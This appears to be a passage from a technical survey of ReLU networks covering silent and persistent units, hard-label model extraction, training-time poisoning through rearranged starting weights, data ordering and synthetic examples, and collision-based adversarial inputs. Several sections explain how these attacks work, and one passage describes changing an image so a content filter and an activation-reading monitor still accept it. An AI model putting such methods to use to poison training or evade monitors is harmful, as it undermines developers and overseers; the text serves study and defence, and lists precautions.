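Ablating units one at a time misses redundancy, even when each effect is computed exactly. Suppose two units, each with activation 2, feed into the cap. Their sum is 4 and the output is 1. Removing either one reduces the sum to 2 but leaves the output at 1, so each unit appears to have no effect. Removing both lowers the output to 0.

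Group ablation detects this by removing units together. Choosing the groups is difficult because 256 units form 32,640 pairs and 2^256 possible groups in all. A common shortcut is to build a group greedily, adding at each step the unit whose removal changes the output least. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this among low-output candidates in *Lazare, veni foras*. They could switch off 128 gated units together in each of two language models with little average change in predictions. Ranking units by output size alone did worse.

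Units that each affect the output can also have no effect as a group. Removing both cancelling units leaves the output unchanged, but removing either one changes it by 2 if their activation is 1. A fault or an edit that affects only one of them would therefore change the output.

| Case | Activation | Gradient | Change if one unit is removed | Change if both are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit with activation 1, pooled with a unit at 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
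| Single unit with outgoing weight 0.001 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 | not applicable |
| Two duplicates feeding the cap | 2 each | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two cancelling units | 1 each | 2 and −2 | 2 | 0 |

The table gives the size of each change, ignoring its sign. In the pooling row, removing both units changes the output by 3, but removing the larger one alone changes it by 2. A large effect from removing a group is therefore not always evidence that every unit in it matters.

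### Silent units in language models

The best-known count, by Voita and colleagues, covers the OPT models, which use ReLU, making "never active" easy to define. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the units in some layers never activated. These units were all in the first half of the network. Larger models generally had a higher share of silent units, and their remaining units activated less often.

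Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because early layers detect simple patterns such as individual words, and a large model has enough units to dedicate some to each pattern. They found 5,351 units in the largest model that responded to only a few tokens each, usually variants of one word. One of them detected "weather", and a count like theirs would classify it as silent if the texts never mentioned the weather. Other units activated only at the first few positions of a text, so they would also be counted as silent if the sample left out those positions.

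If the 20 million tokens in the test were independent, the 3/N rule would give 95% confidence that any given silent unit activates on fewer than about 1.5 in 10 million tokens. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the evidence is weaker.

The OPT model with 350 million parameters had no silent units. It applies layer normalization, a rescaling of the signal, after each attention or feed-forward block, while the other models apply it before. A single exception doesn't prove that normalization was the cause, but it shows that one cannot estimate the number of silent units from a model's size alone.

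The OPT figures are now mainly of historical interest, because most current language models use gated units with hardly any exact zeros. A recent exception is Nemotron-H-8B, whose feed-forward layers use squared ReLU. *BitSparse* (2026) found that 92.73% of the activations in these layers were zero on average. The share varied little across 256 batches of data and never fell below 91.76%. In a model with 162 million parameters, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

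These percentages measure activation sparsity, the share of activations that are zero on a typical input, which is different from the share of silent units. If ten units each fire on a different tenth of the inputs, 90% of their activations are zero but none is silent. If one unit always fires and the other nine never do, 90% are also zero, but nine units are silent.

For gated models, one has to choose what counts as close enough to zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* sets this cutoff separately for each list of activations. It keeps the largest ones, by absolute value, until they make up a fraction p of the total, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 10, setting p = 0.9 keeps the first three and removes 40% of the activations, while p = 0.8 keeps the first two and removes 60%.

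The study then measures "critical sparsity", the largest share of activations that can be set to zero while the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. In tests on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, larger models generally tolerated more zeros. Of the places where the rule can be applied, the product of the two branches tolerated the most. The gate's output alone usually tolerated no more than the layer's input, even though the gate is the part that pushes values toward zero.

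Critical sparsity also varied substantially between tasks. The models generally tolerated more zeros on tasks where they were more accurate, so a sparsity level that is safe for one task may be harmful for another.

This procedure is a form of group ablation, but the group changes with every token, so a unit removed on one token may be essential on the next. *BitSparse*'s percentages and critical sparsity are therefore not modern equivalents of the 70% that Voita and colleagues found, which describes a fixed set of units across a whole collection of texts.

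### Units that almost never switch

Ito and colleagues studied how rarely a network's most extreme units change state. They trained fully connected ReLU classifiers on either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Each network had 20 layers, with 256 units in each hidden layer. They used He initialization for the weights, started the biases at zero, and trained for 30 epochs with the Adam optimizer and a learning rate of 0.00001. Test accuracy averaged 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST over five networks per dataset.

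The researchers then gave the networks Gaussian noise, drawing every input value from a normal distribution. For each unit they estimated p, the probability that it is active. In each layer they recorded the smallest p and the smallest 1 − p, the probability of being inactive, among the 256 units. Both minima fell exponentially with depth. For comparison, they tested an untrained network on a billion noise inputs.

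Some units never changed state in the sample. Ito and colleagues treat these units' probabilities as too small to measure, not as zero. The number of units counted as silent or persistent therefore depends on the choice of ε.

Geometry probably explains part of the decline. The cosine of the angle between two independent Gaussian inputs with many values is close to 0. ReLU makes every activation zero or positive, which makes the two signals point in more similar directions. For very wide layers with He initialization and no biases, the cosine is 1/π, or about 0.32, after one layer and about 0.49 after two, and it keeps rising toward 1. As signals from different inputs become more alike, a unit is more likely to respond to all of them in the same way. This calculation applies to random weights, and training can change the result.

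The result covers only the most extreme unit in each direction, so it is weak evidence about the typical unit. Most units in a layer could switch often even while the minimum falls. The inputs were also noise rather than pictures. Units that are silent on noise may still respond to handwritten digits, and the reverse is also possible. Noise is still a sensible choice for studying someone who wants to copy a network without having its training data.

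### Why persistent units matter for copying a network

Someone trying to copy a network sends it inputs and tries to work out its weights from the outputs. In the hardest version, the network returns only the predicted class. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, showed how to do this for ReLU networks by studying the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

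Within one linear region the boundary is flat, and it can bend only where a unit switches on or off. The copier starts with two inputs that get different labels and repeatedly halves the distance between them to find a point on the boundary. The copier then follows the boundary until it bends, which happens where some unit's pre-activation is exactly zero. From several bends caused by the same unit, the copier can work out that unit's weights up to a scale factor, and a further test shows which side of the bend is active. Once the copier knows all the weights in the first layer, the same method works on the second layer, and so on.

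Carlini and colleagues used this attack to recover 935,370 parameters from an image classifier with 832 units in four hidden layers. They argued that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They acknowledged that the attack would miss any unit that does not affect the decision boundary, but considered such units unlikely in a normally trained network.

The attack needs each unit to switch. For two random inputs, the probability that a unit is active on one and inactive on the other is

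2p(1 − p)

Ito and colleagues examined a million bends and found that each unit's share of them was roughly proportional to this number. If either p or 1 − p is one in a million, the number is about two in a million. Someone with N queries is therefore unlikely to find a bend for a unit whose rarer state has a probability below 1/N. If that probability shrinks exponentially with depth, the number of queries needed grows exponentially too. The successful copy of a four-layer network does not conflict with this finding, which is about how the number of queries grows as networks get deeper.

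Silent and persistent units are equally hard to find, but leaving out a persistent unit harms the copy more. A silent unit outputs zero on almost every input, so the copier can replace it with zero. Replacing a persistent unit with zero removes a signal that the later layers use all the time.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a first-layer unit computes h = max(0, 2x + 1). This unit is always active. A unit in the next layer computes

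max(0, 3h − 4) = max(0, 6x − 1)

With h replaced by zero, the second unit outputs max(0, −4), which is zero for every x. In the original network, it reaches 5 at x = 1.

In a larger network, the missing unit also distorts the weights that the copier recovers in the next layer. For a given unit there, the copier combines the bends into a matrix and looks for the weight vector that the matrix turns into zero. Leaving out one persistent unit removes one row and one column. Call the remaining matrix G and the remaining true weights w. They satisfy

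(G − ββᵀ/α) · w = 0

The number α measures how much the missing unit's output varies near the bends, and the vector β measures how closely this variation follows that of the other units in its layer. The copier knows neither α nor β, so has to look for the direction that G alone brings closest to zero. This gives the right answer only in special cases, such as when β is perpendicular to w.

To measure the error, Ito and colleagues left out one persistent unit in the ninth layer and tried to recover the units in the tenth. They used networks with 16 to 256 units per layer and collected 10 million bends for each. More bends reduced the error at first, but the improvement levelled off. The remaining error, measured as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the true and recovered weights, was smaller in wider networks. According to the fitted trend, doubling the width reduced it by about 54%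 on MNIST and 65% on Fashion-MNIST, but someone copying a network cannot change its width.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, recovers the persistent unit through the layer above it. In the example, the first unit never switches, but the second switches at x = 1/6. By observing this switch, the copier can recover the combined rule 6x − 1 up to a scale factor. This doesn't reveal the separate weights 2 and 3, but the copy doesn't need them. As long as the first unit stays active, its ReLU has no effect, so the copier can leave it out.

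If a layer has several persistent units, each unit in the next layer provides a different combination of their weights. Enough combinations determine the span of the original weight vectors, and any set of vectors with the same span is sufficient. Ito and colleagues tested this on MNIST networks with 64, 128 and 256 units per layer, whose fourth layers contained 1, 2 and 13 persistent units respectively. Over 30 repetitions per width, the method identified the correct number of persistent units, and the largest angle between the recovered space and the true one was about 10^−8.

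Chen and colleagues met the same obstacle under easier conditions, since their attack uses the network's exact numerical outputs. They used about 166 million queries to copy a modern version of LeNet-5, a small classifier for handwritten digits. They recovered all of its convolutional layers but only 93.33% of the weights in the first fully connected layer, and attribute the gap to dead and persistent units. The missing share is equivalent to the weights of eight of that layer's 120 units.

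Cross-layer extraction has so far worked under idealized conditions, in which the copier knows the architecture, can submit any numbers as input, and can locate every bend without error. In practice, rounding errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Ito and colleagues leave open whether a copier could overcome them.

Even under these conditions, the copy can differ from the original on inputs where a supposedly silent unit switches on or a supposedly persistent unit switches off. With n persistent and m silent units, the copy matches the original with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε on inputs from the reference distribution. For 50 such units and an ε of one in a million, that is at least 99.995%. The copy could therefore pass every ordinary comparison with the original and still lack whatever the original does on the remaining inputs.

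## Attacks that make units die during training

An attacker who can interfere with training can try to silence units. If enough units stop working, the network learns slowly or badly, but the attacker does not choose which predictions go wrong. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call these training-time availability attacks, meaning attacks that reduce a network's ability to learn.

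Such attacks are more useful to a saboteur than to a dishonest supplier. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, points out that a company training a model for a client could not use one, because the inaccurate model would fail the client's validation. *Adversarial Initialization* (Grosse, Trost and colleagues, 2019) describes a more promising target, a company that is working on a new problem and does not know what accuracy to expect. If a competitor tampers with its software, the company may decide that the problem is too hard and give up.

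### Rearranged starting weights

Adversarial initialization changes only the order of a network's random starting weights. Take two positive inputs, x1 and x2, and two layers of two ReLU units each, with all biases at zero. Suppose the random draw gave the first layer the weights −0.6, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The attacker gives both negative weights to one unit and both positive weights to the other:

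- u1 = max(0, −0.6·x1 − 0.2·x2)
- u2 = max(0, 0.3·x1 + 0.5·x2)

For positive inputs, u1 is always zero and u2 is always positive. The second layer drew −0.7, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, and the attacker attaches the positive weights to u1 and the negative ones to u2:

- v1 = max(0, 0.2·u1 − 0.7·u2)
- v2 = max(0, 0.9·u1 − 0.4·u2)

The positive weights now multiply zero, while the negative weights multiply a positive number. Both v1 and v2 are therefore zero for every positive input, no gradient gets through, and neither layer can learn. Each layer still contains exactly the weights that were drawn for it, so their mean and variance look normal.

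The same arrangement works in large layers because random variation matters less as a unit receives more inputs. If the weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the lower half of them averages about −0.8σ. With n inputs, the average pre-activation of a unit that receives only these weights falls in proportion to n, while its random variation grows only with √n. For inputs whose variance is twice their squared mean, and zero bias, Grosse and colleagues' formula gives such a unit about an 85% chance of being off with 4 inputs and 98% with 16. With 128 inputs, the chance that it is on is about 2 in a billion. An untampered random draw would almost never produce this arrangement; for an 8 × 8 weight matrix, the chance is about 1 in 1.8 × 10^18.

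A network that learns nothing would make its owner suspicious, so Grosse and colleagues also tried two weaker versions. Soft knockout makes the block of low weights smaller or larger than half the matrix, so some units may be active. The shift attack keeps the even split but moves the second layer's pattern sideways, so a chosen number of units stay active.

*On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, a later version of the paper, reports the results most fully. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments used fully connected networks with 392 units in the first hidden layer and 49 in the second. The CIFAR-10 experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network. The researchers trained 50 networks per setting from different random seeds, for 300 epochs (200 for LeNet), and recorded the best test accuracy of each.

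Soft knockout was hard to control because the fully connected networks either never learned or reached normal accuracy after a delay. On Fashion-MNIST, all of them failed when the low block held more than 30% of the weights, but most recovered when it held 20%. The shift attack allowed finer control. It could limit accuracy to about 50% on MNIST, where normal networks exceed 98%, and to slightly more than 50% on Fashion-MNIST, where they exceed 90%. With a shift of eight, LeNet averaged 43% or 50% on CIFAR-10, depending on how many filters the attack altered, compared with 65% normally.

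However, the attacker had to silence nearly every unit, because ten active units were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST and twelve on Fashion-MNIST. The attack also had little effect on small networks for spam and credit data, whose layers have too few weights for the averages to be reliable. Batch normalization and residual connections, which are common in current networks, would probably weaken it too, but Grosse and colleagues tested only plain fully connected networks and LeNet. Avoiding ReLU is not a complete defence, because a variant for sigmoid networks, which shrinks the gradients instead of silencing units, kept MNIST accuracy below about 70%.

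The attack is hard to detect from the loss curve because the few remaining units train normally. To see whether a victim would find the cause, Grosse and colleagues read 115 questions about badly performing networks on two programming help sites. Only four had answers that might have exposed the attack, and three of those concerned networks with more obvious symptoms. Changing the learning rate did not fix the networks. On MNIST, it raised the best accuracy from 40% to 55%, far below the normal 99%.

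Anyone who suspects the starting weights can easily check and fix them. Plotting a weight matrix reveals the blocks of low and high values, and Grosse and colleagues note that shuffling the weights undoes the attack. Drawing new weights with the same tampered library would repeat the attack.

### Harmful orderings of the training data

An attacker who cannot edit the weights may still control the order of the training examples. For example, a unit might again have weight 0.5 and bias 0.1, with a learning rate of 1. Two training examples both have x = 1, and their upstream gradients stay fixed at 0.5 and −0.5.

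If the example with gradient 0.5 comes first, the weight falls to 0 and the bias to −0.4. The unit is then off for every input, so the other example has no effect on it. In the opposite order, the weight and bias first rise to 1 and 0.6, then return to their starting values of 0.5 and 0.1, and the unit stays active.

Li and colleagues try to exploit this effect with a method that starts from the victim's initial weights and picks training examples one at a time. At each step, it tries every remaining candidate and keeps the one whose update leaves the smallest sum of weights in a target layer. The attacker then places the selected examples before the rest of the training set. Choosing 100 examples from a pool of 5,000 candidates takes about 495,000 trials.

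They tested this on a fully connected ReLU network trained for five epochs on the 60,000 MNIST training images. The table shows the network's test accuracy.

| Examples placed first | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96% | 95.45% | 95.93% |
| 20 | 93.02% | 94.77% | 95.39% |
| 50 | 92.73% | 94.20% | 95.67% |
| 75 | 91.95% | 93.77% | 95.27% |
| 100 | 92.06% | 93.82% | 95.04% |

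Ordering 100 examples lowered accuracy by 0.89 percentage points after five epochs, which is 89 more errors on 10,000 test images. Each row comes from a single run with the same random seed, so we can't tell how much accuracy varies by chance. Placing 20 examples first did more lasting damage than placing 50, which suggests chance matters at this scale. All the attacked networks kept improving.

A small sum of weights also doesn't guarantee silent units. If one unit has a weight of −10 and nine units each have a weight of 1, the sum is −1, but nine of the ten units are active for any positive input. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not the number of dead units, so their experiment doesn't establish that any units died.

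Ordering can do much more damage when the attacker controls it throughout training. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) sorted examples by their loss. They estimated the loss with a separate, smaller network trained on the same data, so they needed no access to the victim's model. On CIFAR-10, rearranging whole batches reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Rearranging individual examples across batches reduced its best accuracy to between 26% and 31%. The network reached that accuracy in the first epoch, while the attacker was still collecting data, and afterwards its accuracy was mostly near random guessing.

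This attack exploits the assumption that each batch is a random sample of the data, and it doesn't depend on ReLU. It is therefore strong evidence that the order of the data affects training, but not that it does so by making units die.

### Synthetic training examples

Shuffling the data would destroy a chosen order, so Li and colleagues also designed attacks that survive shuffling. The attacker first puts a private copy of the model into a bad state, using either a harmful ordering or soft knockout, and computes a reference update in that state. The attacker then creates synthetic images whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as that update and adds them to the victim's training set. To create the images, the attacker uses gradient inversion, a technique from privacy research that reconstructs training images from gradients.

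The victim starts from its own random weights and shuffles all the training images. This makes the attack more realistic but weakens the reasoning behind it, because the images produce the intended gradients at the attacker's weights but may produce different ones at the victim's.

In each single-digit test, Li and colleagues added 200 synthetic images, all labelled as the same digit, which increased the training set by 0.33%. After five epochs, most of these networks were about 86% to 88% accurate, compared with about 96% after clean training. When the images came from the ordering method, accuracy fell to this range for every digit except 9, where the images did almost no harm. With soft knockout, the networks for eight digits ended near 87%. The network trained with images labelled 6 rose from about 87% to about 94% or 95% in the last epoch, and the one trained with images labelled 9 also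 recovered.

These drops in accuracy are much larger than those from ordering, but dead units may not be the cause. If the ten-unit result from Grosse and colleagues also holds for this network, nearly a whole layer would have to fall silent before accuracy dropped. More simply, the network may have misclassified most images of one digit. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST test set, so this would lower accuracy by roughly the ten points observed. Accuracy for each digit would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues report only the overall figure.

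The test with all ten digits, which added 2,000 synthetic images (200 per digit), also fits the simpler explanation. The network still recovered to about its clean accuracy with both methods. If the images worked by killing units, ten times as many should have done at least as much harm, whereas a balanced set could plausibly do less if they worked by confusing the network about one digit. A comparison with 200 random images under a single label would help separate the two explanations, but the experiments include only clean training as a baseline.

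Wrong labels can silence units in some conditions. In the random-label experiments in *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks*, they did so by lowering the units' biases. The paper also proves that a large enough learning rate kills every hidden unit in a simple network without biases, and it reports that a much smaller rate than the theorem requires was enough on MNIST. But it studied training with entirely random labels, whereas the synthetic images made up one example in 300.

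The short training time is another reason for caution. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) tested a different attack on the full MNIST dataset, adding 3% poisoned data and training for 100 epochs. The attack lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 1.5 points, from 98.04% to 96.54%, while randomly flipped labels lowered it by only 0.05 points. The 1.5-point drop comes from one attack and is not an upper limit. The paper warns that networks trained for fewer steps are likely to underfit, which would distort the measured effect. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which tests a newer attack, also trains every network to convergence before measuring the damage.

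Li and colleagues obtained a loss about six times as large with one-ninth of the poisoned share, but they trained for only five epochs. They acknowledge that the network might recover with longer training. Their result is so far a proof of concept on one dataset and one network.

### Access and ordinary precautions

The attacks require different access, so a precaution that stops one may do nothing against another.

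| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Precautions that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial initialization | Control of the code that sets the starting weights, but no knowledge of the data | Starting weights from a trusted source, or shuffling the weights |
| Ordering by Li and colleagues | The model, its starting weights and its data, plus control of the order | Shuffling the data after the last step the attacker controls |
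| Synthetic examples by Li and colleagues | The model, its loss function and its data, plus the ability to add examples | Checking where added data came from and screening it for unusual examples |

A fresh initialization that the attacker cannot see should also disrupt the ordering attack, because the attacker plans the order for particular starting weights, but Li and colleagues did not test this. Fresh initialization and shuffling are not enough to stop the attack that uses synthetic images, since the victim already used both.

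Shuffling also depends on a trustworthy source of randomness. Shumailov and colleagues point out that an attacker could hide in the operating system, the disk, the storage service or the software that draws the random samples. They recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind each batch came from.

Monitoring activation rates on a fixed sample of data, before and during training, is a direct way to look for dead units. Adversarial initialization should be visible before the first update, because most units in the affected layers are already off. One highly rated answer in the survey of programming questions recommended looking for layers whose activations are all zero, but the question was about a network that was not learning at all.

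The other two attacks may leave less of a trace. Li and colleagues suggest monitoring activations, auditing the order of examples and screening for poisoned data, but they did not test any of these defences. Healthy networks can also contain many silent units, so a high count alone is not evidence of an attack. It is better to compare the count with the range from several clean runs of the same network with different seeds.

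## Different inputs that the network cannot tell apart

The attacks in the last section act on a network during training. An attacker who has access only after training can still exploit the network's collision sets, which are sets of inputs that produce identical activations. In a real layer, a collision set can have hundreds of dimensions and may include images that people would put in different classes.

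### The collision set of a ReLU layer

Take a layer with d inputs and N ReLU units, where unit i has weight vector w_i and bias b_i. Let t be an input, and let N+ be the number of units that are active on it. Another input x produces the same activations as t exactly when

- w_i · x + b_i = w_i · t + b_i for each unit that is active on t,
- w_i · x + b_i ≤ 0 for each unit that is inactive on t.

An active unit outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so x has to reproduce that value exactly. For an inactive unit, x only has to keep the pre-activation at or below zero.

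Each equality confines x to a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, so the N+ equalities leave a flat space of at least d − N+ dimensions. Each inequality cuts away one side of that space or leaves it whole. The remaining region is a convex polytope, which has flat sides, contains the straight line between any two of its points and may extend to infinity. If every inactive unit is strictly below zero on t, x can move slightly from t in any direction within the flat space without switching a unit on, so the polytope also has at least d − N+ dimensions. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) derive the polytope this way in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*. All points in the polytope produce the same activations in this layer, and therefore in every later layer and in the output.

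For the input (0.9, 0.1) in the three-unit example, only h1 is active, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 dimension. The equality for h1 fixes x1 at 0.9. The inequality for h2 requires x2 to be at most 0.5, and the one for h3 requires it to be at least −1.9. The system accepts only values from 0 to 1, so x2 can range from 0 to 0.5, as before.

Now take a first layer with 784 inputs, the size of an MNIST image, and 256 units. It is tempting to blame ReLU for everything this layer loses, but 256 weighted sums can measure at most 256 independent directions, whatever activation function follows. The layer therefore loses at least 784 − 256 = 528 dimensions before ReLU does anything. If the weight vectors are independent, ReLU adds one dimension for each inactive unit:

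| Active units | Lost by the weighted sums | Added by ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 528 | 0 | 528 |
| 128 | 528 | 128 | 656 |
| 26 | 528 | 230 | 758 |

*Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies both kinds of loss. The directions that the weighted sums miss are the same for every input, and an input can move any distance along them without changing the output. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10, even the largest such changes altered the network's output by less than 10^−14, which is rounding error, while Gaussian noise of the same size altered it by about 5. The directions that ReLU adds depend on the input, and moving along them leaves the output unchanged only as long as the inactive units stay at or below zero. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU never map two different pre-activations to the same value, so they add no directions, but a 256-unit layer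 with any of these activations would still miss the other 528 directions.

### How wide a layer must be to keep all inputs apart

A layer is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari et al., 2020) shows that a ReLU layer without biases is injective if and only if, for every input x, the weight vectors of the units whose pre-activation is zero or positive span the input space. This means that no nonzero direction is orthogonal to all of those weight vectors.

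This condition sets a minimum width. If no pre-activation is exactly zero on an input x, every unit that is active on x is inactive on −x, and vice versa. Both inputs need at least d active units, so the layer needs at least 2d units. With the right weights, 2d is enough. For example, a layer can output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input value x, and subtracting the second from the first gives x back. Puthawala and colleagues prove that every injective layer of this minimum width consists of pairs of units whose weight vectors point in opposite directions. If the layer has biases, units with a negative bias don't count towards the condition, since they are all inactive for inputs near zero.

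Random weights need more than 2d units, because only about half the units are active on any given input and the condition must hold even for the least favourable one. For large layers with Gaussian weights, Puthawala and colleagues showed that injectivity almost certainly fails at 3.3 units per input dimension and almost certainly holds at 10.5. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) cites an earlier conjecture that the change happens at about 8.34 and proposes a different derivation, based on statistical physics. Xie (2026) has now proved in *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* that there is a sharp threshold, which is at least 4 and below 7. Numerical estimates put it near 6.698. For 784 input dimensions, that would mean about 5,250 random units, compared with 1,568 carefully chosen ones, and a layer of 256 units is far below both.

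But a classifier doesn't need to be injective, since it must discard most of the input to turn 784 numbers into ten scores. A layer that fails the condition for injectivity can also be injective on the inputs it receives. Puthawala and colleagues give the example of ReLU units that each copy one input value, which lose nothing as long as all the values are positive. An injective layer can still nearly erase a difference between inputs, as when leaky ReLU shrinks it to a hundredth of its size. Discarding a difference matters for security mainly when that difference changes the true class.

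### Searching for collisions in trained networks

Li, Zhang and Malik looked for collisions in trained networks by finding corners of the polytope. To find a corner, they picked one unit that was inactive on the target image and searched for an input that pushed it as far below zero as possible. They also kept the active units near their original values and the other inactive units near zero. Picking a different unit led to a different corner. Because the search met these conditions only approximately, the resulting activations were very similar, but not identical, to the target's.

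The researchers first tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and a test accuracy of 96.64%. The target was a picture of a 7, and they ran two searches for five corners each. In the search that started from the target, the corners still looked like 7s, though they were harder to make out. In the search that started from a different picture, the corners clearly weren't 7s. They then created 2,000 random mixtures of the corners from each search. The network classified every mixture as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0.

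The corners were 12% to 13% as far apart as two typical MNIST images. For VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier in which the researchers matched activations at the first fully connected layer, the figure was 12% to 24%. The network again gave all 2,000 mixtures the target's class, with confidence between 0.963 and 0.996. The corners can be much further from the target than they are from each other.

The 2,000 mixtures are weaker evidence than they may seem, because mixtures of five points cover at most four dimensions of a polytope that may have hundreds. In the MNIST network, the mixtures also had to collide if the corners did, because the collision set of a first layer is convex. The VGG-16 result is more informative because the collision set there is convex in the activations that enter the fully connected layer, but not necessarily in the pixels. A mixture of two colliding images could therefore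 have fallen outside the set.

Many of the differences between corners were fine-grained noise that people hardly notice. To find more visible differences, the researchers restricted the search to images composed from a library of 37 million patches of real photographs. Starting from a picture of a church, they found visibly different images whose activations nearly matched those of a picture of a cleaver. VGG-16 classified every mixture of these images as a cleaver, with an average confidence of 0.80.

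### Different pictures with identical scores

The collisions above arise because hidden layers discard information. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a classifier whose hidden layers discard nothing. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers, from which one can reconstruct the image exactly. The classifier uses one number per class as a logit, the score from which it computes that class's probability, and ignores the rest. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to ResNet-18's 30.4%.

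To create a collision, the researchers combined the logits of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second image but had exactly the same logits as the first, and so the same probability for each of the 1,000 classes. This worked for almost any pair of images, on both MNIST and ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-152 has no inverse, so for that network they adjusted images step by step until the logits nearly matched, and found the same failure.

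They also used an artificial task to check whether a lack of data was responsible. The network had to decide whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. After training on 500,000 points, it made no errors on 100,000 new ones. Yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards the network for giving the correct label a high probability. Write I(y; x) for the mutual information between label y and input x, which measures how much x reveals about y. If s stands for the logits and n for the ignored numbers, then

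I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

where the last term is what n reveals to someone who already knows s. Cross-entropy increases the first term. Once the logits predict the training labels well, there is little left to gain, even if n contains other strong evidence about the class. On MNIST, a separate classifier that used only the ignored numbers had a test error of 0.34%, slightly better than the 0.39% of the logits themselves.

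To fix this, they train the separate classifier alongside the network. The classifier is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, n, while the network is trained to make it fail. This pushes information about the class out of n and into the logits. With this training, the separate classifier's error on MNIST rose to 27.7%, while the error of the logits stayed at 0.38%. Swapping n now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was.

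A harder test used MNIST images with an extra clue to the class. The researchers removed or scrambled this clue at test time. The table shows the error rates on the changed images.

| Clue in the training images | ResNet, cross-entropy | Invertible network, cross-entropy | Invertible network, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a single pixel | 73.8% | 57.1% | 34.7% |
| Background texture | 87.8% | 73.7% | 60.0% |

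The paper's highlighted improvements of up to 38 percentage points compare the new loss with an ordinary ResNet. In the invertible network, the new loss reduced errors by 22 and 14 points. The network trained with this loss still misclassified more than a third of the images after a single informative pixel was removed. The method also requires an invertible network.

### One input, two kinds of adversarial example

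Suppose an image looks like a dog, but a network classifies it as a goose. The image is a perturbation-based adversarial example if the attacker started from a correctly classified dog, because the prediction changed while the true class stayed the same. It is an invariance-based adversarial example if the attacker started from a correctly classified goose and changed the true class without changing the prediction. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, without a limit on the size of the change, the two descriptions differ only in the starting image.

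The three-unit network, for example, predicts class A for the input (0.9, 0.4). The correct class is B, because a reading of x2 above 0.3 signals a fault in the earlier scenario.

| Starting input | Prediction there | Correct class there | What changes on the way to (0.9, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | A | A | The correct class |
| (0.9, 0.7) | B | B | The prediction |

An attacker who starts at (0.9, 0.1) stays in the collision set, and h2 stays off throughout. If the attacker starts at (0.9, 0.7) instead, they lower x2 until h2 switches off.

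Limiting the size of the change makes the distinction useful again. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note that invariance attacks on a prediction are trivial without such a limit. An attacker who wants a picture that a network mistakes for an 8 can look through ordinary digits for one that the network already misclassifies as an 8.

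### What an attacker gains

An attacker can use an invariance-based example to preserve a favorable decision. If a content filter accepts a picture, the attacker can change what the picture shows while the filter still accepts it. If the activations also match those for the original picture, a monitor that reads only those activations can't detect the change. A small perturbation that changes the predicted class isn't guaranteed to evade such a monitor.

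However, the dimension of a collision set is a poor measure of this danger. Most changes to pixel values along 656 dimensions just add noise, and the resulting image either keeps its true class or no longer depicts anything. Tramèr and colleagues count an image as an invariance-based example only if people can assign it a new class.

The images are also often unlike natural data. Some of the colliding 7s were visibly degraded, and some of the invertible network's ImageNet pictures had coloured artifacts, although most looked close to natural. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2024) calls such examples "out-of-distribution pathological samples" from the model's perspective. A person or a separate filter that examines the picture may notice them. The searches described here also used the network's gradients or its exact inverse, which outsiders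 usually lack, and they targeted laboratory models rather than deployed systems. An attacker with that much access could often start from the forbidden picture and add a small perturbation instead.

The same property can have legitimate uses. Chen, Li and colleagues suggest protecting private pictures by adding large changes that the network ignores, so that people can't recognize the pictures but the network still can. These changes usually don't work on other networks, so they could also help identify a particular model.

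### Paths along which confidence stays constant

A level set contains all the inputs to which a network assigns the same confidence for a given class. It is larger than a collision set because only the confidence for that class has to match. A smooth function of d inputs, even a linear one, normally has level sets of d − 1 dimensions, so their size alone is unsurprising. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) examines what kinds of images they contain.

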